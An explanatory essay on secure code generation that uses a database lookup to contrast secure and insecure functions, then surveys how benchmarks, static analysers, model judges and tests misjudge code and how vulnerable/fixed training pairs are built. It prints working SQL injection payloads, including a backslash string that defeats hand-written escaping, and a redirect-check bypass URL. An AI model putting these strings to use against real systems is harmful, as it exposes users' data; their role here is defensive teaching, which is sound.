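# Many valid programs for one specification: why datasets of vulnerable and fixed code are not enough to teach secure code generation

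## One request, many working programs, and only some of them secure

Secure code generation is the task of getting a language model to write programs that do what a user asks and also resist attack. Developers often describe the program they want in a sentence or two of plain language, and current models usually return something that runs but may not be safe to deploy. In *CWEval*, a benchmark for secure code, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) found that a notable portion of the code they collected from models worked but was insecure. They add that such flaws are harder to spot than plain errors, especially for people with little security training.

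One common remedy is to train a model further on pairs of programs, each made up of a vulnerable program and the same program with the flaw fixed. Each pair shows one secure program for one request, but most requests can be met by an enormous number of secure programs, and by many others that work but are open to attack. It is therefore unclear how much a model can learn about the difference between secure and vulnerable programs from one example of each.

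### Looking up a user by name

Suppose a developer asks for "a function that looks up a user by name in the database". The program is in Python, the database is MySQL, and a table called `users` holds an id and a name for each user. Programs query such a database in a language called SQL. Here are four short functions that a model might plausibly return:

```python
# String joining
def find_user(db, name):
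    cur = db.cursor()
    cur.execute("SELECT id, name FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
    return cur.fetchall()

# Parameterised query
def find_user(db, name):
    cur = db.cursor()
    cur.execute("SELECT id, name FROM users WHERE name = %s", (name,))
    return cur.fetchall()

# Object-relational mapper
def find_user(db, name):
    return db.execute(select(User.id, User.name).where(User.name == name)).all()

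# Hand-written escaping
def find_user(db, name):
    safe = name.replace("'", "''")
    cur = db.cursor()
    cur.execute("SELECT id, name FROM users WHERE name = '" + safe + "'")
    return cur.fetchall()
```

With string joining, the name `alice` produces a query that ends in `name = 'alice'`, as the developer intended. The name `' OR 'a'='a` produces one that ends in `name = '' OR 'a'='a'`. Since `'a'='a'` is always true, the database returns every user. This is SQL injection, in which text that should have been data becomes part of the command. It is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of software weakness. The entry, MITRE's *CWE-89*, has a nearly identical example, where a query meant to show people only their own items shows them everybody's. On servers that accept several statements at once, a slightly longer string deletes the table's contents.

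The parameterised query has a placeholder, `%s`, where the name should go, and the program passes the name as a separate value. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security foundation, explains that the database can then always distinguish code from data. If an attacker enters SQL code as the name, the database only searches for a user with that name.

An object-relational mapper (ORM) is a library that represents database rows as objects in the programming language and writes the SQL itself. SQLAlchemy is a widely used Python ORM, and the log in the *Using SELECT Statements* part of its manual shows that it sends an expression like the one above to the database as a query with a placeholder and a separate value. The two functions therefore do much the same thing, although their code looks different.

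The hand-written escaping routine doubles every apostrophe, which is a valid way to write an apostrophe inside an SQL string and makes the function work for `O'Brien`. However, MySQL's *String Literals* documents that a backslash before an apostrophe also makes it an ordinary character. An attacker can therefore submit `\' OR 1=1 #`. After the routine doubles the apostrophe, the query ends in `name = '\'' OR 1=1 #'`. MySQL parses `\'` as a character in the name and the next apostrophe as the end of the name. The condition `1=1` then matches every row, and the `#` comments out the leftover apostrophe.

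| Version | Ordinary unit tests (`alice`, a name nobody has) | `O'Brien` | Hostile name `' OR 'a'='a` | Hostile name `\' OR 1=1 #` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String joining | pass | syntax error | **returns every user** | no rows |
| Parameterised query | pass | correct | no rows | no rows |
| Object-relational mapper | pass | correct | no rows | no rows |
| Hand-written escaping | pass | correct | no rows | **returns every user** |

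The string that defeats the escaping routine fails against the function that joins strings, because there the backslash disables the apostrophe the attacker needs. Someone who tried only one of the two hostile names would wrongly conclude that one of the two flawed functions was secure.

Experienced developers also leave gaps in escaping routines. PostgreSQL's own quoting functions mishandled text with invalid encoding, which allowed injection when a program used their output to build input for PostgreSQL's command-line terminal (*CVE-2025-1094*). OWASP lists escaping as "strongly discouraged" and calls it frail compared with the other defences.

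Using a particular library doesn't guarantee secure code either. Django, a Python web framework, builds its standard queries with parameters, but it also lets developers write raw SQL, which they have to make safe themselves. GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* includes a lookup that passes the name as a parameter but is still vulnerable because the programmer put quotation marks around the placeholder, a two-character difference from the safe version.

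### The functionally correct programs and the accepted set

Some notation helps here. Let *x* be a request and *y* a program. Write *f*(*x*, *y*) = 1 if *y* does what *x* asks on ordinary inputs, and *s*(*x*, *y*) = 1 if *y* is secure, with 0 otherwise. Then

F(*x*) = { *y* : *f*(*x*, *y*) = 1 }

S(*x*) = { *y* : *f*(*x*, *y*) = 1 and *s*(*x*, *y*) = 1 }

F(*x*) is the set of functionally correct programs, and S(*x*) is its accepted subset. The parameterised query and the ORM version are in S(*x*), while hand-written escaping is only in F(*x*). String joining is in F(*x*) only if `O'Brien` doesn't count as an ordinary input, but it would pass a test suite of plain names.

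Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, use the same construction for questions in general. They assume an unknown reward function that equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, and collect the answers with reward 1 into a set, which they note can be huge. If the reward is 1 only for programs that both work and are secure, their set is S(*x*). Their learner has to produce only one good answer rather than reproduce them all, which also fits code well.

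A program must both work and be secure. A function that returns nothing for any name is secure but useless. In a subtler example from MITRE, a program strips the apostrophe from "O'Reilly" before storing the name. This might reduce the risk of injection, but the database then holds the wrong name.

Whether a program belongs to S(*x*) also depends on things outside its text. When MySQL's `NO_BACKSLASH_ESCAPES` setting is on, the server treats the backslash as an ordinary character, and the attack on the escaping routine fails. So *x* has to include the environment the program will run in, even though the developer's request rarely mentions it.

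Why is F(*x*) so large? Part of the answer is trivial variation. If a function has three internal names and a programmer has ten sensible choices for each, naming alone turns one program into 1,000. The order of independent statements, the layout and the comments multiply that again. None of this affects security. Other differences go deeper. A programmer can choose another library, or move the query into a stored procedure (SQL code that lives in the database itself), or change the algorithm altogether:

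```python
# Filtering in Python
def find_user(db, name):
    cur = db.cursor()
    cur.execute("SELECT id, name FROM users")
    return [(i, n) for i, n in cur.fetchall() if n == name]
```

This function fetches the whole table and compares the names in Python. It would be slow on a large table, but the name never enters an SQL command, so it can't cause SQL injection. The function therefore belongs to S(*x*), although it uses neither a placeholder nor an ORM. A learner that had learned to label code secure when it contains `%s` would reject this function and accept the lookup with quotation marks around its placeholder.

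### Why the request and ordinary tests do not pick out the accepted set

The request is little help, because it usually contains nothing about attackers. *DualGauge* (2025), a benchmark, uses the term "specification-only code generation" for cases where a model gets a natural-language description and no surrounding code. "Look up a user by name" is one such specification, and every function above satisfies its wording. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) attributes the problem to the gap between what developers know and what they type. Any senior engineer knows that a program should store passwords only as slow salted hashes (scrambled forms that make guessing the password slow) and that a retried payment must not charge the customer twice, but these rules are so familiar that people leave them out of the prompt.

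Unit tests do not fully fill the gap, because they check only a small sample of expected inputs. A unit test runs a small piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a test might call `find_user` with `alice` and check that Alice's row comes back. Programmers choose these inputs to represent normal use. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of successive generations of models, calls code that passes its functional tests "functionally plausible" instead of correct.

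For security the sampling problem is much worse. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the inputs a function meets in normal use would expose a flaw, and that a tester draws *n* inputs at random from normal use. The chance that at least one of them exposes the flaw is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the probability *p* that an input from normal use exposes the flaw is one in a million, 100 tests drawn from normal use have about a one in 10,000 chance of exposing it. But an attacker looks for a string that works and can submit it every time, however rare it is among real names. So unlike functional correctness, which mostly concerns typical inputs, security depends on the worst input anyone can find.

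Checking security therefore requires other methods. A security test runs the program on hostile input and checks whether harm results. In the tests that *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* uses, a program fails only if it behaves insecurely under the attack, no matter how suspicious its code looks. A static analyser looks for vulnerabilities in the source code without running it. One example is CodeQL. Its rule for SQL injection, which GitHub documents on the page with the misquoted placeholder, reports queries built from user-provided data without sufficient cleaning. Both methods only approximate *s*(*x*, *y*). The table above shows how a security test with a single hostile name can go wrong.

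### How a model arrives at one program

A language model writes code as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the request and everything written so far. The software around the model picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole program *y* = (*y*₁, …, *y*ₜ) is the product of the steps:

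π(*y* | *x*) = π(*y*₁ | *x*) · π(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) · … · π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

The security of the lookup function depends largely on which token the model chooses after `WHERE name = `. A quotation mark leads towards string joining, and `%s` leads towards a parameterised query. At a low setting of a parameter called temperature, the model mostly chooses the most likely tokens, and raising the temperature makes it choose less likely ones more often.

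Developers adjust these probabilities by further training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) they supply requests *x*ᵢ with reference answers *y*ᵢ and change the model's parameters so as to minimise

−Σᵢ log π(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

The sum is small when the model gives the reference answers high probability. It includes no other programs, so it doesn't measure whether an alternative was secure, insecure or broken. In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, the model generates its own programs, some procedure scores each one, and training makes high-scoring programs more likely and low-scoring programs less likely. The procedure could be unit tests, security tests or both. It can give the same score to two programs that share almost no tokens.

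### How varied working programs are in practice

The size of F(*x*) matters in practice only if people and models often write different programs for the same request. Jangra and Muresan (2026) measured this variety in *DivAlgo*. They started from programming-contest problems with many correct human submissions in C++, and kept the 7,623 for which automatic measures and language-model judges could find two clearly dissimilar solutions. They tested models on 1,000 of these problems. In 428 of the 1,000, the two chosen solutions use different paradigms. For one problem, one person simulated the process step by step with an array, while another used bitmasks and a table of precomputed jumps. In another 280, the solutions share a paradigm but use different techniques, and in 212 they differ only in data structure. In the remaining 80, all three labels match.

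To put a number on the variety within a group of programs, Jangra and Muresan use the Vendi score. A separate model turns each program into a vector (a list of numbers), which they trained to place programs with similar algorithms close together. For *n* programs, the similarities between all pairs form an *n*-by-*n* table *K*, with 1 for identical vectors and 0 for unrelated ones. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of *K*/*n*, which add up to 1, then

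Vendi = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

If all *n* programs are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0 and the score is 1. If all are completely dissimilar, every eigenvalue is 1/*n* and the score is *n*. Four programs that form two pairs of duplicates score 2. The score therefore behaves like an effective number of different programs, but it is not a literal count of algorithms. For example, in a small set of hand-picked pairs, programs with different behaviour, such as quick sort and bubble sort, had an average similarity of 0.65, and two programs that similar score about 1.6 rather than 2.

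The human solutions averaged 14.27, from a pool with a median of 25 solutions per problem. Jangra and Muresan then drew 50 programs per problem from each of 24 models and scored the correct ones. The most varied model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reached 4.84, about a third of the human figure, with twice as many programs per problem as the human median. In the three models they examined more closely, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 added roughly 1 point and raising it to 1.2 added another half point, while the weaker models produced fewer correct programs. Pooling the output of all 24 models gave only 6.69, since the models tended to use the same approach, usually the one most popular among people.

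Asking for variety worked better. Repeatedly prompting Gemma 4 31B to write a solution unlike its previous ones raised the score to 8.83. On the 412 problems with at least 25 correct solutions each from the model and from humans, the model reached 70.5% of human variety at equal sample size. So the models can produce many of the alternatives but seldom do so unprompted. Even explicit instructions had a limited effect. Naming a paradigm other than the model's usual one raised the share of programs that used the named paradigm from 15.4% to 34.7%.

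These numbers may not carry over directly to security. The problems are contest puzzles that survived a filter for variety, the human programs come from many authors while each model is a single author, and nobody tested the programs against attackers. A database lookup also leaves less room for clever algorithms than a contest puzzle. The pattern still seems relevant, because a model that favors string joining will probably return it most of the time, and drawing more samples may mostly yield more copies. Jangra and Muresan also note that RL that rewards only functional correctness often concentrates a model's output on repeated implementations. That reward is the same for every program in F(*x*), so it does not favor those in S(*x*).

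## Deciding which programs to accept as correct and secure

Anyone who builds a secure-coding dataset, or trains or tests a model, needs a way to decide whether a given program belongs to the accepted set S(*x*). Nobody can list every member of S(*x*), so people rely on a check, a procedure that takes a request and a program and accepts or rejects the program. A check makes a false acceptance when it accepts a program that is broken or insecure, and a false rejection when it rejects one that works and is secure. False rejections are easy to overlook because the person who writes the check often has only one valid program to try it on.

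### Similarity to a reference program

The easiest check compares a program's text with the reference program and accepts anything similar enough. This can let insecure programs through, since one insecure version of the database lookups above differed from a safe one by only two quotation marks.

A flaw in the compiler for Vyper, a language for blockchain programs, is a more serious case. When a program rebuilt an array from its own elements, the compiled code stored the array's new length before it copied the data. Bounds checks then passed when they should have failed, so the program could read and write past the end of the array. The fix copies the data first and then stores the length. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, points out that if someone swaps those two lines back, every functional test still passes. A similarity check would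 almost certainly accept the swapped version too, because it contains the same lines as the reference.

The same task also produced a program that a similarity check would probably reject by mistake. Anthropic's model Fable 5.1 rewrote the compiler function to copy the elements one at a time and then store the length. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that this version passed the security tests with a similarity of only 0.27 to the original fix. For a library that removes dangerous markup from web pages, the model's secure version had a similarity of 0.09, and a threshold low enough to accept it would accept almost anything. The original fix moved six lines, while the model rewrote a method of about 300 lines and added a defence that the original lacked.

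### Static-analysis rules

A static analyser looks for code patterns that experts associate with a weakness. It doesn't need a reference program, so in principle it can accept any secure program, however it is written. In practice, its rules describe particular ways of writing a flaw.

Peng and colleagues show how CodeQL, the analyser that many earlier evaluations used, can misjudge programs. In their example, a program must check that a URL supplied by a visitor belongs to a permitted site before redirecting the visitor there. One CodeQL rule looks for unsafe checks that use Python's `in`, `startswith` or `endswith`. It flagged two insecure programs, missed two others that differed only slightly, and wrongly flagged a secure program.

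The test `"example.com" in url` is insecure because it accepts `https://evil.test/?example.com`. The test `url.find("example.com") >= 0` accepts the same URLs but uses none of the three operations. Using `endswith` is unsafe on a whole URL but can be safe on a hostname that a parser has extracted, so a rule that matches the word `endswith` will sometimes flag good code.

Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, measured how often such mistakes occur. They compared CodeQL's results with those of CWEval's security tests on code that three models had written for the CWEval tasks. CodeQL missed 66% of the insecure cases and flagged 18% of the secure ones. Analysers also miss vulnerabilities in fragments of code. Peng and colleagues found that the analyser still flagged only 562 of the 1,916 samples listed as vulnerable in CyberSecEval,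 an earlier benchmark made from open-source code, because many of the snippets were incomplete.

Static analysis is more accurate when people choose weaknesses that suit the tool. Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) covers 80 short completion tasks and only four weaknesses, all of which the company's analyser detects accurately. On average, 56% of the models' completions passed, with 83% for SQL injection and 12% for log injection, in which an attacker's text corrupts a program's log. Veracode, which sells the analyser, says that some false positives and false negatives are unavoidable in static analysis. Its analyser is not flow sensitive, so it ignores the order in which statements run. An analysis of that type could not tell the two Vyper versions apart. Apart from security, Veracode checked only that the code compiled, so the 56% includes any secure program that compiles but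 does not do what the task asked.

### A language model as judge

A language model can judge a program without fixed rules, which should help with unfamiliar ways of writing the same thing. But it has to work out what the program will do from the text, which may not contain enough information. For example, whether the backslash attack on the hand-written escaping routine works depends on a server setting. A judge that sees only the text cannot be right under both settings, however capable it is, because accepting the routine is a false acceptance where the attack works, and rejecting it because of the attack is a false rejection where the attack fails.

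The models that Le and colleagues tested as judges made many mistakes even on self-contained tasks. GPT-5.2, reading the source code of the CWEval programs, missed 28% of the insecure cases and flagged 50% of the secure ones as insecure. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most accurate of the three models, missed 27% and flagged 37%. The models caught far more of the insecure code than CodeQL did, but they also rejected far more of the secure code.

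Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report*, use a panel of models and take a majority vote, though only for weaknesses that are hard to test by running the program, such as weak cryptography or passwords written into the code. Voting reduces some errors more than others. If three judges each miss 28% of insecure programs, and their mistakes are independent, a majority misses

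3 × 0.28² × 0.72 + 0.28³ ≈ 0.19

or 19%. If each judge wrongly flags half of the secure programs, however, the majority also wrongly flags half of them. Different models have probably learned from much of the same material, so their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, and the gain from 28% to 19% is then too optimistic.

### Tests of behaviour

A test runs a program and checks its behavior, so two programs that behave identically get the same result even if they share no code. CWEval relies entirely on such tests. Its 119 tasks cover five programming languages and 31 CWEs, and Peng and colleagues built each task in the same way.

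Peng and colleagues began with a documented weakness and wrote a specification in which it could arise. The specification has to state the facts that make security matter, such as that a URL comes from a user and that the program will redirect to it. If the URL always came from a trusted list, a program without any check would be secure, and the task could not test security. The specification also must not warn the model, so they avoided words such as "safe" and "unsafe", even in variable names. They kept the tasks simple so that a model that fails the functional tests after security training has probably lost some ability or become too cautious, rather than misunderstood the request.

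Next they wrote the tests. The functional tests compare the program's output with the expected output. The security tests can also look at other effects of running the program:

- For denial of service, where hostile input makes a program run for a very long time, the test sets a time limit.
- For memory errors in C, the test compiles the program with AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports invalid memory access while the program runs.
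- For SQL injection, the test checks whether the hostile input has damaged the data.

The functionality and security tests run on the same program. Many earlier evaluations measured functionality on one set of tasks and security on another, so a model could score well on both by solving algorithm puzzles and avoiding security-sensitive code.

Finally, Peng and colleagues wrote one secure program and at least one insecure program for every task. The secure program must pass all the functional and security tests, while each insecure program must pass all the functional tests and fail at least one security test. This confirms that the flaw is real and that a developer could plausibly overlook it.

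Tests still accept some insecure programs because they try only some of the possible attacks. The escaping routine, for example, withstood the first hostile name. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that code which passes their tests may still be exploitable through inputs they did not try. Some tests don't examine behaviour at all. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (LSCBench) partly from an existing collection of vulnerabilities with ready-made tests. Their security experts found that many of these tests inspected the source text, and that a program could sometimes pass by including the right comments. The experts rewrote the tests and, as a safeguard, pasted the lines of the real fix into the vulnerable program as comments and required the tests to reject the result.

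False rejections usually come from assumptions about the interface between the test and the program. In the lookup example, the parameterised query needs `db` to be an ordinary database connection, while the ORM version needs a session object from its library. If the test always supplies an ordinary connection, the ORM version will crash and be counted as a failure, even though it is secure and works when given a session. To prevent this, either the specification has to define `db` or the test has to supply the object each program needs.

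### Func-Sec@1

CWEval's main score counts only programs that pass both the functional and the security tests. Suppose a model writes *n* programs for a task and *c* of them pass everything. If someone draws *k* of the *n* programs at random, the chance that at least one of them passes everything is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The average over all tasks is func-sec@*k*. For *k* = 1 the formula reduces to *c*/*n*, and the average is Func-Sec@1, the share of tasks on which a single generated program can be expected to work and be secure.

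For example, suppose a model writes ten programs for each of two tasks, and seven pass every check on one task and two on the other. Func-Sec@1 is (0.7 + 0.2)/2 = 45%. For *k* = 2, the chances that at least one of two programs passes are 42/45 and 17/45, which average about 66%. The higher figure is of little use to a developer who can't tell which of the two programs is secure.

The joint score can't be worked out from separate scores for functionality and security. Suppose a model writes one program for each of ten tasks, and eight programs work and eight are secure. If the two broken programs are also the two insecure ones, eight programs are both functional and secure. If the broken and the insecure programs are different ones, only six are. In general, with a share *F* of functional programs and a share *S* of secure ones, the joint share *J* satisfies

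max(0, *F* + *S* − 1) ≤ *J* ≤ min(*F*, *S*)

If 80% of programs are scored as correct and 80% as secure, the share scored as both can be anywhere from 60% to 80%. It would be 64% if the two properties were independent, but there is no reason to expect that, since a program that does nothing passes most security tests and a complete program has more places for a flaw.

In CWEval's original results, which covered models released in 2024, GPT-4o's code was functional 81% of the time and both functional and secure 50% of the time. Newer and much smaller models do about as well or better. Le and colleagues measured a Func-Sec@1 of 53% for GPT-5.4-nano and 61% for GPT-5.4-mini, without special help.

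### When tests demand one implementation

Peng and colleagues wrote the tests for their benchmark from scratch, which is rare. Benchmark tests more often come from real projects, where a programmer fixed something and added tests for that fix. Such tests can depend on details of the fix that no other solution would share.

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes its tasks from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects. In 2024 OpenAI hired engineers to filter out faulty tasks, and the 500 that remained became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, describes a second look at 138 of the 500. These were the problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

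- In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests enforced specific implementation details, so they rejected many correct programs.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the problem description did not mention.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The audit covered the problems that were hardest for models, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 if all the others are sound.

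In one of the faulty problems, the issue is a request for pylint's diagram tool to read Python type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. A program that reads type hints correctly but gives the function another name fails before any test of its behaviour can run. In another problem, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original programmer fixed three issues at once, and the tests cover all three although the description contains only one.

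Overly specific tests also favour models that remember the original fix, because they reject solutions that people and models find on their own. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its staff had judged almost impossible. One of them required an `edit_only` parameter, which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

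OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing its 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while software engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests were so strict that they rejected correct programs. Some prompts left out requirements that the tests enforced, and others pointed towards the wrong behaviour. The engineers also found that 9.4% of the tasks had tests that covered too little, so incomplete fixes could pass.

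These audits concern functionality, but security tests taken from projects have the same weakness. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a security benchmark called SusVibes, and in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* they warn that a secure program may fail tests written for a different secure program. They read all their security tests by hand and rewrote those that depended on the original implementation.

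This work is still needed when tests are validated automatically. Benchmark builders normally confirm that the vulnerable program fails the security tests and that the fixed one passes. A test that requires a function called `get_annotation` could meet both conditions and still reject secure programs that don't have one. Finding these false rejections requires running the tests on other secure programs. For the database lookup, a reasonable starting set would be the parameterised query, the ORM version and the function that filters in Python.

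### The gap between working and secure code

SusVibes has 186 tasks from real Python projects and covers 79 CWEs. Zhao and colleagues found changes that repaired a vulnerability and took the version of the project just before each repair. One AI agent then deleted the vulnerable feature, and another wrote a request for the feature that described only what it should do. The model under test has to add the feature back to the codebase. These codebases average 236,000 lines. The project's existing tests check whether the new code works, and tests that came with the repair check whether it is secure.

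One task asks for a Django function that verifies a password. Django's repaired code takes about the same time whether or not an account has a usable password. A version written by Claude 4 Sonnet returned immediately when there was no usable password. It gave the right answers, but an attacker could work out which usernames exist from the difference in response time. In the original experiments, the same model, running in the agent SWE-agent, wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks and secure working code for 11.8%.

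Scores have since risen considerably. Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for AI-written code, runs newer models on an extended version of SusVibes. In September 2026, Haynes reported that Fable 5.1 produced working code on 87.2% of the tasks and secure working code on 37.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 82.1% and 34.1%. In both cases about 42% of the working programs were secure, compared with roughly 30% for the companies' previous models. These scores exclude tasks whose security tests require details a model could not guess, and they count apparently memorised solutions as failures. According to Compagna, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 32.4%, but would have come first with 46.4% if memorised solutions had counted.

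The agent software around a model also affects the result, and functional scores predict security poorly. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, which covers runs up to May 2026, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in the Cursor editor. Both produced working code on 84.9% of the tasks, but GPT-5.5's code was secure on 24.0% and Opus 4.6's on 11.2%.

SecCodeBench-V2 has a narrower format, in which a model writes or repairs a single function inside a complete project. Chen and colleagues derived its 98 scenarios, covering 22 CWEs in five languages, from past vulnerabilities in Alibaba's internal code. If the functional tests fail, the model sees the error messages and can try again up to three times. Only working code goes on to the security tests. Le and colleagues measured a Func-Sec@1 of 40.6% for GPT-5.4-nano on this benchmark, and somewhat more than 64% for Claude Opus 4.8. The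 smaller tasks probably contribute to the higher scores, since the model doesn't have to find its way around a large codebase.

BaxBench (2025), at the other extreme, gives the model no existing code. Wu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues describe it as 392 tasks, covering 13 CWEs in six languages, in which a model builds a backend, the server side of a website or app. Security experts wrote attacks to run against the finished application. The tasks combine each scenario with different programming frameworks, so the attacks can't depend on how one program is written.

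Wu and colleagues built LSCBench by turning each of 150 vulnerabilities into three tasks of different sizes, in which the model fills in a function, writes a whole file or rebuilds a large part of a project. Across the six models tested, 73.6% to 91.3% of programs worked, but only 16.4% to 25.1% were also secure. Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of Fable 5.1, had the highest share of programs that were both working and secure.

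| Benchmark and source | Model and agent | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, extended (Haynes) | Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| SusVibes, extended (Haynes) | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| SusVibes (Le and colleagues) | GPT-5.4, average of three agents | 68.8% | 20.3% | 29% |
| SusVibes (Le and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, average of three agents | 81.9% | 20.8% | 25% |
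| LSCBench (Wu and colleagues) | GPT-5.6-Sol, Codex | 89.1% | 24.7% | 28% |
| LSCBench (Wu and colleagues) | Qwen3.8-Max, Claude Code | 89.3% | 22.0% | 25% |

SusVibes and LSCBench define "SecPass" differently. On SusVibes, it means that a program is both functional and secure, while on LSCBench it means only that the program passes the security tests.

The benchmarks also differ in how much security guidance they give the model. Endor Labs asks models to follow security best practices, whereas the prompts in LSCBench's main runs do not mention security. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6-Sol's joint score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and the share of working programs hardly changed. So a good part of the gap on LSCBench seems to come from models not using secure coding practices they are already capable of. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, however,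 gained only 1.1 points from the same sentence.

Some of the remaining failures may be due to faulty checks. OpenAI treats a task as faulty if its tests enforce requirements that nobody could reasonably infer from the prompt. Security benchmarks deliberately enforce unstated requirements, because real users leave them out. This seems fair for SQL injection, since any competent developer knows that a user's name should not become part of a command. It is less clearly fair for information exposure, where the program must withhold certain data but the specification doesn't say which. On LSCBench, the six models together succeeded in only 0.7% of attempts at such tasks, and the added sentence barely helped. Wu and colleagues conclude that models don't think about how their code will be used and attacked. That may well be right, but some of these specifications may also contain too little information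 for anyone to infer the intended policy. None of the six models produced a secure working program for 252 of the 450 tasks, so those tasks would be a sensible place to look for faulty tests.

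## Building a dataset of vulnerable and fixed programs

Some datasets contain pairs of vulnerable and fixed programs collected from the history of real software projects, where programmers found and repaired the flaws. In others, a language model wrote the programs. Many datasets also include an instruction for each pair, describing what both programs do.

### Fixes from repository history

Programmers usually keep a project's code in a repository, which stores its past versions. Each saved set of changes is a commit, with a short message that describes it. A commit that repairs a vulnerability provides a pair of programs, the vulnerable code before the change and the fixed code after it. In one Python web project, for example, a function inserted users' text into a web page without neutralising any scripts it contained. An attacker's script could then run in other people's browsers, a flaw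 known as cross-site scripting. The repair passes the text through a library function called `escape` and leaves the rest of the function unchanged.

This example comes from SVEN, a dataset and training method that He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, built from three existing collections of commits. CrossVul and BigVul draw on the CVE list, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities in particular products. VUDENC searches commit messages on GitHub for keywords. He and Vechev inspected the commits by hand and found that many were unsuitable:

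- VUDENC listed one commit as the repair of a path traversal flaw, which lets a user reach files outside a permitted directory. The commit only changed a directory name, but its message contained words such as "path" and "fix".
- Another commit repaired a real vulnerability and also tidied up code that had nothing to do with it.
- A third stopped an out-of-bounds read with a check that exists only inside the network tool tcpdump, so a model could not use it in other programs.

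They kept 803 pairs of functions in Python and C/C++, covering nine CWEs. About a quarter of the pairs involve SQL injection in Python. The laborious inspection seems to have been worthwhile, since a model trained on all 15,207 pairs from the same commits did worse on both security and functional correctness. Researchers still train on the 803 pairs, as in *DeepGuard* (2026) and *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026).

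In *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation*, Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2024) merged three collections, without inspecting them, into a dataset of 4,900 commits with 14,622 C and C++ files. After they trained one model, CodeGen2, on the fixed code, the share of its programs that were secure rose from 56% to 62.4%.

He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, replaced most of the manual work with an automatic pipeline for their method, SafeCoder. They first ran a lightweight filter on more than 145 million GitHub commits. The filter searches commit messages for keywords associated with each weakness and discards any commit that changes more than 40 lines or more than two files, because large commits usually make other changes as well. About 150,000 commits remained.

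In the second step, CodeQL analyses the whole project before and after the commit. The pipeline keeps a commit only if CodeQL finds a weakness of a given type before the change and none of that type afterwards. The analysis worked for only 25,000 of the commits. It failed for the rest mostly because their projects depended on libraries that the pipeline could not find. Among the commits it could analyse, CodeQL confirmed 1,211 fixes.

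Next, He and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to read both programs in each pair and write an instruction of at most two sentences. The instruction had to describe what the programs have in common and leave out anything specific to security, so that it would resemble the requests developers type. Finally, they removed some apparent CodeQL mistakes and some examples of the most common weaknesses, and added ten examples for one weakness whose existing examples were too alike. The final dataset has 465 pairs, covering 23 CWEs in six languages.

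The pipeline yields roughly one pair for every 300,000 commits. The pairs are spread unevenly across types of flaw, with 76 for cross-site scripting, seven for inadequate encryption strength and one for wrongly assigned file permissions. Flaws that CodeQL can't detect never enter the dataset.

### The RSA pair

One of the seven pairs for inadequate encryption strength has the instruction "Write a Python function that generates an RSA key." RSA is a widely used encryption method, and longer keys are harder to break. The two programs are identical except that the secure one calls `RSA.generate(bits=2048)` and the vulnerable one calls `RSA.generate(bits=1024)`. He and colleagues give 2,048 bits as the recommended minimum.

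In the notation introduced earlier, a learner can conclude that the 2,048-bit program is in the accepted set S(*x*), and that the 1,024-bit program is in F(*x*) but not in S(*x*). Since nothing else differs, it can also conclude that the key size is responsible. But the pair does not show where the boundary lies. "At least 2,048", "exactly 2,048" and "anything except 1,024" all fit both programs. Here are some other ways to create the key:

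| Call | Secure? | Difference from the reference program |
|---|---|---|
| `RSA.generate(bits=4096)` | yes | larger key |
| `RSA.generate(bits=1536)` | no | key still too small |
| `rsa.generate_private_key(public_exponent=65537, key_size=2048)` | yes | another library |
| `subprocess.run(["openssl", "genrsa", "-out", "key.pem", "2048"])` | yes | runs a separate program |
| `RSA.generate(bits=2048, randfunc=random.Random(1).randbytes)` | no | predictable random numbers |

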